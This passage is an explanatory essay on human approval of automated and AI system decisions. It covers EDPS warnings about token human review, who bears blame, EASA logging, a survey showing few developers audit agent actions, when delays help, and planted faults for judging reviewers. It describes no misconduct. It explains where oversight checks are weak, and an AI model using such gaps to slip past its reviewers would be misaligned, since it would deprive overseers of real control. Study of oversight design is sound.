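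EDPS warns against adding a person to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It also points out that people may lack real authority to refuse, or fear the consequences if they overrule a system that later proves right. In one of its examples, an external advisory group had no power to change how England's exams regulator applied the algorithm it used to standardise grades in 2020. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS suggests treating the system as though it made the decisions automatically.

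Approval can be useful even when the reviewer isn't very good at spotting faults. It may deter organisations from letting a system propose actions that no named person would want to defend. It also creates a record for investigators, and the delay gives other people a chance to notice a problem.

Deterrence is the weakest of these benefits if the reviewer takes all the blame, because the designer and the employer have little reason to change anything. It can also backfire by making reviewers afraid to refuse. For deterrence to work, the people who control the display, the workload and the deadline must share the responsibility.

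EASA wants aviation AI systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigation. Besides a name and a time, a useful record of consent would include what the reviewer could see, which pages they opened and how long they had. Without these details, investigators can't tell whether the reviewer was careless or the fault was practically impossible to detect. Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

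Whether slowing down helps depends on what happens during the delay. A pause before launching a Patriot missile could give someone time to identify a friendly aircraft, but a pause when two airliners are converging uses up the time needed to separate them.

Planted faults could also help decide who is responsible after an accident. It is reasonable to ask why a reviewer approved a fault that most trained reviewers catch under the same conditions. But if most of them miss it too, the designer and the employer are more responsible than the reviewer.
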